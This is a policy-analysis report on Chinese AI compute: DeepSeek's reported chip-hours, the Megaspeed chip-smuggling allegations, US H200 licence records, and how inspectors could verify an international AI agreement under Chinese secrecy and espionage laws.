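National totals cannot show what one laboratory did with its chips. DeepSeek is the most studied case because it publishes far more about its training than most developers do. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* gives 2,048 H800s and 2.788 million chip-hours, and the two figures are consistent.

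Outsiders can also compare the 14.8 trillion training tokens that DeepSeek reported with the size of its model, which anyone can check because DeepSeek published the parameters. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* applies the common Chinchilla rule of thumb, under which a developer should train on about 20 tokens per parameter. For 671 billion parameters, that is about 13.4 trillion tokens, close to the reported figure.

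DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 further training in step-by-step reasoning, which took much less computation than training V3 itself. In a paper in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek reported using 512 H800s for 198 hours to train an experimental version, R1-Zero, and for about 80 hours to train R1. That makes about 142,000 chip-hours, and preparing training data took another 5,000. At $2 per chip-hour, the total of 147,000 costs $294,000, the figure that appeared in headlines. It does not include the cost of training V3.

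DeepSeek also acknowledged that it owned A100s and had used them for early experiments on smaller models. Nvidia could sell A100s to China until the US controls of October 2022.

None of these calculations can identify the chips DeepSeek used. Gregory Allen, a former US defence official, testified to Congress that nobody could ever legally sell an H100 in China, whereas H800s were legal for about a year. If DeepSeek had used H100s, saying so would have meant admitting to a breach of US law, so its claim to have used H800s doesn't settle which chips it used. Allen also noted that there was no public evidence of large-scale smuggling of Nvidia chips before October 2023.

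The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek held around 50,000 chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s, with the rest mostly H20s. An H20 has only about 15% of an H100's computing power, so the whole stock amounts to roughly 25,000 H100-equivalents. Running all 50,000 chips for a year would provide 438 million chip-hours, and V3's training run would account for about 0.6% of them.

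Later accusations concern Blackwell chips, which the United States has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. In December 2025 the news site The Information reported that smugglers had set up servers in data centres abroad, let inspectors see them, then dismantled them and shipped them to China for DeepSeek. Nvidia said it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and found the idea far-fetched, but followed up every tip. The senior US official who spoke to Reuters in February 2026 said DeepSeek's Blackwells were in Inner Mongolia.

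| Claim | Who made it | What an outsider can check | What an outsider cannot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s | DeepSeek | The arithmetic, and roughly how much work a model of this size needs | Which chips did the work, and how many |
| R1 took 147,000 chip-hours on 512 H800s | DeepSeek | The arithmetic | Which chips did the work, and how many failed attempts came before |
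| DeepSeek has access to about 50,000 chips | SemiAnalysis | Whether the figure fits known sales to China | The figure itself, since the firm's sources are private |
| DeepSeek has Blackwells in Inner Mongolia | An unnamed US official | Whether a suitable building exists, from satellite images | What is inside it |

China's tighter laws did not stop DeepSeek from publishing these details. Both papers appeared after the 2023 Counter-Espionage Law and the 2024 revision of the secrets law had taken effect. American law gives DeepSeek a stronger reason than Chinese law does to keep quiet about which chips it used, which is what outsiders most want to know.

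### Following the owners of Megaspeed and Century Litong

Ownership records can show who is behind a company that holds chips. Megaspeed became front-page news in November 2026 because Alice Huang, the businesswoman who used to control it, had had a relationship with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. US officials say she passed information about him to Chinese intelligence. China calls the allegation a fabrication.

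*The New York Times* then used company documents and a confidential analysis by the intelligence firm Strider to examine companies connected with Alice Huang's family and associates. According to the summary in Albeu's *Nvidia scandal*, about $3.6 billion from Chinese government funds went through these companies to technology projects, including data centres with Nvidia chips.

The links run through several owners.

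1. An investment company controlled by Alice Huang's sister held 27% of Century Longteng, which operates data centres.
2. Century Longteng set up Century Litong in 2023. Century Litong is an Nvidia partner that rents out servers.
3. Jiangsu Lettall Electronic, a manufacturer, bought into Century Litong in 2023 and owned all of it by mid-2024.
4. Lettall also owns 80% of Nanjing Jinning Microwave, which says that Chinese radar and missile systems use its components.

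A server-rental company and a supplier of missile parts thus have the same parent. The missile business does not necessarily use the servers, and the *Times* found no evidence on whether the Chinese military had used the computing power. Century Litong denies any business relationship with Alice Huang.

Such links are common enough that they prove little on their own. An earlier study of China's AI data centres by Strider and SCSP found that 88 of the 856 organisations involved, about one in ten, had documented ties to the army, the defence industry or organisations under US sanctions.

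The work on Megaspeed shows that well-funded investigators could still trace Chinese owners in late 2026, despite the restrictions on company databases. Strider employs former intelligence officers and China specialists, and the newspaper independently confirmed many of the links. Strider's analysis is not public, so readers have to rely on Strider and the newspaper.

Reuters used a registry that think tanks have rarely mentioned, in which China's central bank records equipment that companies lease or pledge for loans. According to The Korea Times' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026), dozens of filings covered up to 764 servers and computing modules worth $270 million. Much of the equipment was at one data centre in Shanghai. A subsidiary of AVIC, the state-backed aircraft maker, financed 128 of the servers.

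These filings are unusually precise, probably so that lenders can find their collateral. One lease lists 128 servers with eight graphics processors each, 1,024 chips in all, and a computing power of 989 petaflops (a petaflop is 10¹⁵ operations per second). An H100 has a peak 16-bit rate of about 0.989 petaflops, so a thousand of them would provide the registry figure. An H20 is nearly seven times slower, so the chips are almost certainly not H20s.

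But the H800 and the H200 have the same peak rate as the H100, and Chinese companies could buy H800s legally until October 2023. The lease dates from 2024, but the servers may already have been in the country for some time. As Reuters acknowledged, the filings don't show when or how the equipment arrived, so they can't establish that anyone broke US law.

In *How Nvidia chips came within reach of Chinese military despite restrictions*, Mozur and Satariano tried to trace the computing power to its users by analysing hundreds of Chinese records and interviewing about a dozen people. Three of those people said that Megaspeed's main customer and backer was the internet company Alibaba, which had co-founded Zhejiang Lab, a research institute with military ties.

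Alibaba won contracts for three stages of a computing centre that local officials describe as the laboratory's work. The state-owned company that issued the contracts sells computing power to the laboratory and advertises access to restricted Nvidia chips. The company's contract with another supplier specifies hardware that matches Nvidia's.

Mozur and Satariano could not determine whether any chips from Megaspeed served the laboratory. Alibaba says it provides no services to the military. The evidence does not connect the company that rents the computing power to the people who use it, because only the operator's logs, not tenders or company registers, would show who ran which job.

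Buckley and Barnes report that the Ministry of State Security helps companies acquire and smuggle chips, which could explain why some of these supply chains are so obscure. Officials told them that the effort is at least two years old and that the team in charge reports directly to the minister, Chen Yixin. The team also collects intelligence about chip supply chains.

Outsiders can check one part of this account. In April 2026 Chen wrote in a Communist Party journal that the ministry should deepen its struggle against foreign blockades and promote AI. His article confirms that the subject is a priority, but it does not mention smuggling, and the officials who did are anonymous.

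In December 2026 Reuters reported on 110 contracts, orders, advance payments and financing agreements from 2024 and 2025 linked to Megaspeed. Mediafax's *Afaceri de 13,3 miliarde de dolari cu tehnologie Nvidia* gives their total value as $13.3 billion, almost three times the $4.6 billion of hardware that Megaspeed had reportedly imported by late 2025. The $13.3 billion total is a poor guide to the number of chips, because a deposit, an order and a loan can all concern the same server and some orders may never have gone through. Reuters said the documents did not prove that the equipment had gone to China illegally or that Chinese companies had used it remotely.

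### What American licence records add

American officials hold some of the best evidence on which Chinese companies buy which chips, because Nvidia has to ask the US government for permission to sell them. On 19 November 2026 a US House committee published confidential licence records for the H200 and a comparable AMD chip, which the United States began to allow into China in December 2025.

Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that companies sought permission to ship 3.4 million of these chips by May 2026 and that the Commerce Department approved 879,000.

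| Company | Chips approved |
|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 |
| Baidu | 43,000 |
| BYD | 4,000 |

An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, so the approved chips exceed Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled in by the end of 2025. But few of the approved chips seem to have arrived. In July a Commerce official said shipments had begun but were very few. According to Business Today's *Trump admin cleared 272,000 AI chips for Chinese tech giants*, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from H200 sales to China in the three months to October, then stopped all shipments.

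The applications are even weaker evidence of what companies own. Alibaba sought about 950,000 chips and received approval for 75,000. A company that expects officials to cut its request may ask for more than it needs.

Dhar also reports, in *Nvidia asked to sell chips to companies tied to Chinese military*, that Nvidia had applied to sell more than 40,000 H200s to a company tied to Megaspeed. Nvidia says it has not supplied that company and will not. Dhar says *New York Times* reporters visited the Chinese offices of two other companies named in the records, Maginfra and Beijing New Matrix, and found that the offices were empty and nobody there had heard of either company.

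That check required visiting two addresses in China. An American official could not have done it from Washington, and a Chinese due-diligence firm might now hesitate to do it after the detention of Mintz's employees. The visits suggest that losing investigators in China matters most for small, obscure buyers, about which there is little information online.

American records may soon also cover part of the computing power that Chinese companies use abroad. According to Buckley and Barnes, the US government announced a rule in November 2026 that will require overseas data centres to obtain a licence before supplying large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China. The records would belong to the US government and to data centres outside China, so most Chinese secrecy rules would not apply to them. Independent analysts could use them only if Congress or the department released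 them.

### What developers' own accounts show

Companies that want to sell shares have to disclose costs that private companies such as DeepSeek can keep to themselves. Zhipu and MiniMax, two Chinese AI model developers, went public in Hong Kong in January 2026.

Zhipu spent about 1.55 billion yuan ($215 million) on computing services in 2024, roughly 70% of its research budget, according to its prospectus. At the $2 per chip-hour that DeepSeek assumed for an H800, that would pay for about 108 million chip-hours, which is around 12,000 chips running all year or almost 40 training runs the size of DeepSeek-V3's.

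MiniMax reported spending about $189 million on research and development in 2024. Even if it had spent all of that renting chips at the same price, it could have kept at most about 11,000 running all year. Both companies also rent chips to answer their users, and they report that cost elsewhere in their accounts.

These sums are among the firmest figures on Chinese developers' use of computing power, because auditors have examined the accounts and directors are liable for false statements. Converting them into chip counts is much less certain. If Zhipu had rented weaker chips at half the hourly price, it could have used twice as many chip-hours and spent the same amount. The accounts also do not show whether the chips were in Beijing or Malaysia.

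## What inspection under an AI agreement would require

An auditor can confirm what Zhipu paid for computing, but only someone with access to the machines could determine what they computed. No AI agreement yet gives foreign inspectors that access, so the evidence on inspection consists mostly of proposed designs.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how countries could check compliance with rules on AI work that occupies thousands of chips for months. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* works through three example goals: locating AI chips, confirming that known chips are not doing a large training run, and confirming that testers evaluate the right model. According to both papers, much of the technology is still unbuilt or untested.

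Baker and colleagues divide the job into four checks.

1. The company used its chips as it declared.
2. The declared work obeyed the rules.
3. The declared clusters did no other large job.
4. The country has no undeclared clusters.

A government that wants to cheat will look for the weakest check. If inspectors would catch a false declaration nine times in ten but a hidden cluster only three times in ten, the government would do better to build a hidden cluster, and the system would detect cheating about 30% of the time.

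### The mechanisms and the Chinese laws they would meet

The first six rows of the table are the six largely independent layers of verification that Baker and colleagues propose. The other rows come from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, which also recommends interviews and whistleblower programmes.

| Mechanism | How it works | What it needs from China | Chinese rules it would meet |
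|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Each chip signs a record of its jobs | State consent; designs from chip makers | Export security assessment, if the designs are important data |
| Network taps | Devices copy a sample of the data passing between chips | State consent; the company's account of its jobs | The same assessment; Counter-Espionage Law if nobody approved the device |
| Analog sensors | Power meters show how hard chips work, and inspectors repeat part of the declared work | State consent; code and training data | Export security assessment |
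| Whistleblower programmes | Staff privately report violations | State consent for the channel; a citizen willing to talk | Counter-Espionage Law; secrets law |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff on agreed subjects | State consent; citizens who answer honestly | The same two laws, unless officials approve the disclosure |
| National intelligence | Foreign agencies collect their own evidence | No consent; sometimes a citizen willing to talk | Counter-Espionage Law |
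| Visits and cameras | Inspectors count chips and watch that they stay | State consent; access to buildings | Secrets law at classified sites |
| Location checks | Chips answer signals that reveal roughly where they are | Chips connected to a network | Cybersecurity and data laws |
| Bandwidth limits | Small groups of chips get too little outside connection to train together | State consent and access, but no code | Secrets law at classified sites |
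| Sealed model tests | Approved software tests a model without exposing it | State consent; the model itself | Export security assessment, if the model leaves China |

Some forms of inspection would reveal much less than others. Under a bandwidth limit, a group of 128 chips could exchange data quickly among themselves but would have only a slow link to the outside. The group could still send answers to users, but not the much larger volume of data needed to train one model together with other groups. To check this, inspectors would need to see the cables but not the company's code.

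If inspectors do need code, they could examine it in China. Baker and colleagues suggest a small "trusted cluster" whose machines the inspectors control, while the inspected country guards the room and limits what leaves it, perhaps to a single verdict of "pass" or "fail". This would avoid most of the problem of exporting data. The inspectors would still be foreigners receiving protected material, so the company would need official approval.

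The on-chip layer has a different weakness, because inspectors would have to trust chips from the other side's suppliers. Baker and colleagues doubt that current security features would survive a determined government, and mention that a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security feature in 2020. Until better hardware exists, inspectors would depend more on visits and conversations, which Chinese secrecy law restricts more than it restricts a sealed meter.

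### Compute accounting with numbers

Compute accounting compares declared work with the chips' capacity. If a Chinese company declares 10,000 H100s, those chips can supply up to 10,000 × 90 × 24 = 21.6 million chip-hours in 90 days.

| Use over 90 days | Million chip-hours |
|---|---|
| One training run | 12.0 |
| Answering users | 6.0 |
| Repairs and idle time | 1.6 |
| Total declared | 19.6 |
| Capacity | 21.6 |
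| Unexplained | 2.0 |

The unexplained 2 million GPU-hours are too few for a hidden training run the size of DeepSeek-V3's, which took almost 2.8 million. Two such quarters would provide enough, so inspectors would have to add up the unexplained hours across quarters.

Inspectors also have to check the 12 million chip-hours. They can repeat randomly chosen parts of the training to confirm that the company did the work, then calculate how many chip-hours it should have taken. That number depends on efficiency, the share of a chip's peak speed that a job achieves. An H100 can perform about 3.6 × 10¹⁸ 16-bit operations an hour, so a run of 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations takes about 12 million chip-hours at 40% efficiency and 9.6 million at 50%.

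A company that secretly reached 50% could claim 12 million and hide the other 2.4 million. The hidden amount and the 2 million already unexplained are together enough to train a model like V3.

Baker and colleagues therefore advise inspectors to assume high efficiency. This could cause a false alarm, because an honest company that manages only 40% efficiency could not account for 2.4 million chip-hours. Inspectors could offer it technical help to run faster. Power meters would provide another check, though electricity use also depends on factors such as temperature and the type of calculation.

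### Declaring chip stocks

This arithmetic doesn't cover chips that the company left off its list. In Baker and colleagues' design, owners of large clusters declare their chips, and users declare what they did with them. A list of chips is less sensitive than the code and models that a declaration of use must include. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

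Chinese law would probably permit most declarations of chip ownership, because a private company's chip count is normally neither a state secret nor listed as important data. Companies would probably report to a Chinese ministry, which could correct or falsify the figures before passing them to the inspectors.

Smuggled chips give companies and officials a reason to falsify declarations. A company that declared 20,000 smuggled Blackwells would give American prosecutors a lead to its suppliers. If Buckley and Barnes' sources are right that the Ministry of State Security helps companies smuggle chips, part of the state has the same reason to leave those chips out. An amnesty for chips already in China would weaken this motive, but Washington would have to forgive the smuggling.

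Inspectors can test whether the declared chips are where the company says they are. If 1% are missing, a random check of 300 serial numbers has a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. This check cannot detect chips that the company never declared. Outside estimates of smuggled chips also have such wide ranges that a declared national total could omit several hundred thousand chips and still look plausible.

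Baker and colleagues would close this gap by tracking a random sample of chips from the factory until their destruction. Nvidia, an American company, holds the first records for its chips, but the records for many of Huawei's chips begin in Chinese factories, so inspectors would need access there too. Chips that middlemen resold years ago have no continuous record, and inspectors would have to reconstruct their history from dealers with strong reasons not to disclose it.

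Military clusters pose a harder problem, because neither country's army would welcome foreign inspectors. But if an agreement exempted military sites, a government could move a forbidden training run to one of them.

### Interviews and whistleblowers

A large training run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, according to the count by Baker and colleagues. Builders, maintenance staff, suppliers and accountants may also know that a cluster exists. Inspectors could interview all of them without any new technology, so interviews are the quickest part of the inspection system to set up.

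Baker and colleagues do not know how reliable it would be. A government could restrict a forbidden project to a few loyal, closely watched people, and it will need fewer of them as AI does more of the engineering.

One proposal for protecting informants would have employers regularly send staff to a building that the inspectors control, because a government could tap phones and computers. All visits would last equally long, so that nobody could tell from a visit's length who had reported something.

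Inside, an employee could read the company's declaration on a computer and say whether it matched what they knew. Representatives of both sides would supervise but could not see the screen. The inspectors would take away only a short code, calculated from the declaration's text, to check that the company had made the same declaration elsewhere.

In China today, an employee who said the declaration was false could face an espionage charge. Official approval for the visits would give limited protection, because it covers only the subjects the two governments have agreed on. Those are unlikely to include a secret cluster unless the agreement explicitly protects reports of violations.

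Equal visits also only keep people from being identified. Officers of the Ministry of State Security could still question everyone who attended. To make the channel safe, China would have to pass a law that made these conversations legal and barred officers from asking about them. Employees would also have to believe that the ministry would obey the law, which would be hard after the detentions of the editor Dong Yuyu and the Mintz employees.

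Baker and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers, as the US Securities and Exchange Commission does, and offering them asylum. But the Counter-Espionage Law specifically covers people funded by an overseas body, so a payment would strengthen the case against the informant. Asylum would help only those who can leave China, and the Ministry of State Security can stop Chinese citizens from leaving.

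Interviews depend less on people's courage, because the state can order them to attend. Interviewers would hope that liars contradict one another. An engineer who has rehearsed a false chip count may also have to invent delivery dates and power use, and colleagues interviewed separately would have to invent the same ones. Baker and colleagues think better lie detectors would help but do not recommend developing them, because governments could abuse them.

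Chinese law would hinder interviews and whistleblower programmes differently. Interviews could go ahead with the government's consent, though staff might be too frightened to say anything useful. A whistleblower programme would also need the government to protect people who accuse it.

### Two arguments about Chinese law

Someone who thinks the laws make verification impossible could argue as follows.

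1. Inspectors need records, machines and people inside China.
2. Chinese law forbids giving foreigners much of this evidence without official approval.
3. The officials who grant approval work for the government under inspection.
4. No government approves the release of evidence against itself.
5. Inspectors will therefore see only evidence that favours China.

The first premise is nearly right, though satellites and foreign suppliers provide some evidence from outside. The second and third are sound. The argument fails at the fourth, because a government can approve a procedure before it knows what the procedure will reveal. If inspectors choose the cluster and the day, officials can refuse entry but have little time to rearrange the evidence. Baker and colleagues note that nuclear inspectors can treat a refusal as a sign of violation, and an AI agreement could let its inspectors do the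 same.

The opposing argument says that the laws only move the decision to the state.

1. Foreign inspectors need the government's consent in every country.
2. Chinese law lets officials approve disclosures of secrets and data to foreigners.
3. A government that wants an agreement will grant approval, and can change any law that still stands in the way.
4. Chinese law is therefore no obstacle to an agreement that China wants.

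This argument is right about official visits, but whistleblowers and analysts who read tenders do not need a government invitation. Its third premise is a prediction about how Beijing behaves, and a long dispute over accounting provides a test.

### How American inspectors got Chinese audit papers

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) inspects the auditors of companies that sell shares in the United States, but for years it could not do so properly in China. The Accountant attributes this partly to Chinese rules that keep business records in the country and to laws on state secrets and national security. An AI inspector would face closely related rules.

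Congress responded with the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act of 2020. Under the Act, the board decides whether a foreign authority is blocking its inspections. If so, companies that use the affected auditors must make special disclosures, and eventually American exchanges can no longer trade their shares.

In August 2022 China's securities regulator and finance ministry agreed to give the board access to the papers and staff of any audit firm it chose, "with no loopholes and no exceptions", as the board's chair said in Compliance Week's *‘A step in the process’*. The board immediately tested the agreement by sending 30 staff to Hong Kong for nine weeks to inspect the mainland affiliate of KPMG and the Hong Kong affiliate of PwC, according to the National Law Review. Chinese regulators took part in the inspections.

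Jim Hamilton's blog (2022) reports that inspectors saw complete working papers without redactions, and could interview and take testimony from everyone involved in the audits. They examined eight audits and found numerous deficiencies. Some of these audits were of large state-owned companies and companies in sensitive industries, which China had previously kept from inspectors. In December 2022 the PCAOB withdrew its finding that China was blocking it, and said that only the threat in the Act had made this access possible.

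The PCAOB's access continued after China tightened its laws. Its first inspection reports appeared in May 2023. That November, months after the revised Counter-Espionage Law took effect, the board fined three firms based in China and four individuals a total of $7.9 million, according to its *All International Updates*. It published another report on KPMG's Hong Kong firm in January 2026.

In February 2026 Paul Atkins, the chair of the US securities regulator, said that the new members of the US audit oversight board (PCAOB) would look into suspicions that China was gaming the inspection agreement (Roland (2026), in *US SEC’s Atkins says PCAOB members to review China compliance*). In October the board's chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, spent four days in China, met senior regulators and watched inspections in Shanghai. Caixin's *PCAOB在上海进行审计检查 主席现场观摩* (2026) describes this as the first visit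 to the mainland by a head of the board since the agreement began.

The case strongly supports the prediction that Beijing can open protected records when it wants something in return, though it did so only after years of dispute and a specific threat. The audit inspectors also had an easier job than AI inspectors would. They chose from a known list of firms, and a company that did not want to be inspected could give up its American listing. An AI agreement could not let the owner of a sensitive cluster opt out that way.

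Without an inspection agreement, Chinese hosts decide what visitors see. In July 2026 a commission that advises the US Congress on China sent its first delegation there since 2019. The delegation met officials, think tanks and companies, but not some of the technology companies it had asked to visit, according to World Journal's *暌違7年的中國行結束 USCC：致力每年至少一次訪華*.

### Nvidia and the dispute over location tracking

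China has been much less willing to accept monitoring built into American chips. Fortune (2025) reported that on 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain "backdoor safety risks" in the H20 chip and hand over documents. The regulator said American experts had revealed that Nvidia could already track chips and shut them down remotely. It cited the Cybersecurity Law, the Data Security Law and the law on personal information (Export Compliance Daily, *China Asks Nvidia to Explain Possible Security Risks of Exported H20 Chips*, 2025).

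The regulator also referred to a proposal in Congress, apparently the Chip Security Act, to require tracking in exported chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains one method. A server at a known place sends the chip a message and times how long the chip takes to return a reply that proves its identity.

No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a chip answers a server's message within 10 milliseconds, it is at most 1,500 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. A chip that answers a server in Kuala Lumpur that quickly cannot be in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that the method fails if someone extracts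 the chip's secret key, because another machine could then answer in its place.

By late 2026, chip tracking was closer to becoming routine outside China. Nvidia announced on 30 November that some foreign cloud companies would have to use its Fleet Intelligence tool, which checks what chips they have and where the chips are. The tool already covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Days later, congressional leaders cleared the Chip Security Act for inclusion in the annual defence bill, which Congress had yet to pass (The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*).

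The Act would locate chips but not disable them, as Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) points out. Bill Foster, one of the Act's sponsors, plans a stricter bill next year that would require each advanced chip to verify a licence before connecting. That would come close to the remote control the Chinese regulator feared in 2025.

The summons is good evidence that Beijing would reject monitoring that only Americans control, but weak evidence of how it would respond to monitoring that both countries design and apply to each other, which nobody had offered. Washington would probably object just as strongly to a tracking function that Huawei had written.

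Baker and colleagues propose ways to reduce such fears. Both countries could use identical devices, take samples apart to look for hidden functions and keep the devices off the internet. If chips needed licences to run, the inspected country could issue its own while the other side watched, so neither could switch off the other's computers. The Cyberspace Administration was already demanding the kind of disclosure that mutual checking would require when it asked Nvidia for technical documents.

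### Finding sites that nobody declared

Inspectors with full access to every declared cluster would still need help finding undeclared ones. Baker and colleagues classify satellite images and open-source research as supplements, because a government could build a data centre underground or disguise it as something else. They add that hiding a data centre in these ways costs more and involves more people who might reveal it.

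*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips instead of searching for secret buildings. Developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites, so a developer could split 100,000 chips among 20 sites with 5,000 each. None of these sites would stand out in satellite images the way Huawei's campus at Horinger does.

Tracking works best for chips not yet made. For smuggled chips already in China, inspectors would have to rely on leads from outside research. An analyst might notice new cooling equipment at an undeclared site, find a lease for servers at the same address and trace the tenant through a company register. Inspectors could then ask for an explanation and, if it was unconvincing, request a visit. According to Baker and colleagues, the International Atomic Energy Agency has also often relied on outside leads, learning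 of nuclear violations from national intelligence agencies rather than from its own work.

Chinese law may only move decisions about disclosure to the state, but a government that is hiding a cluster will not approve the release of records that expose it. Analysts therefore need registers, tenders and land records that are open before anyone has a suspicion, and China would have to agree to keep them open to foreigners as part of the deal. The arms treaties of 1972 are a precedent. In them, the United States and the Soviet Union promised not to interfere with the satellites and other technical means that each used to check on the other.
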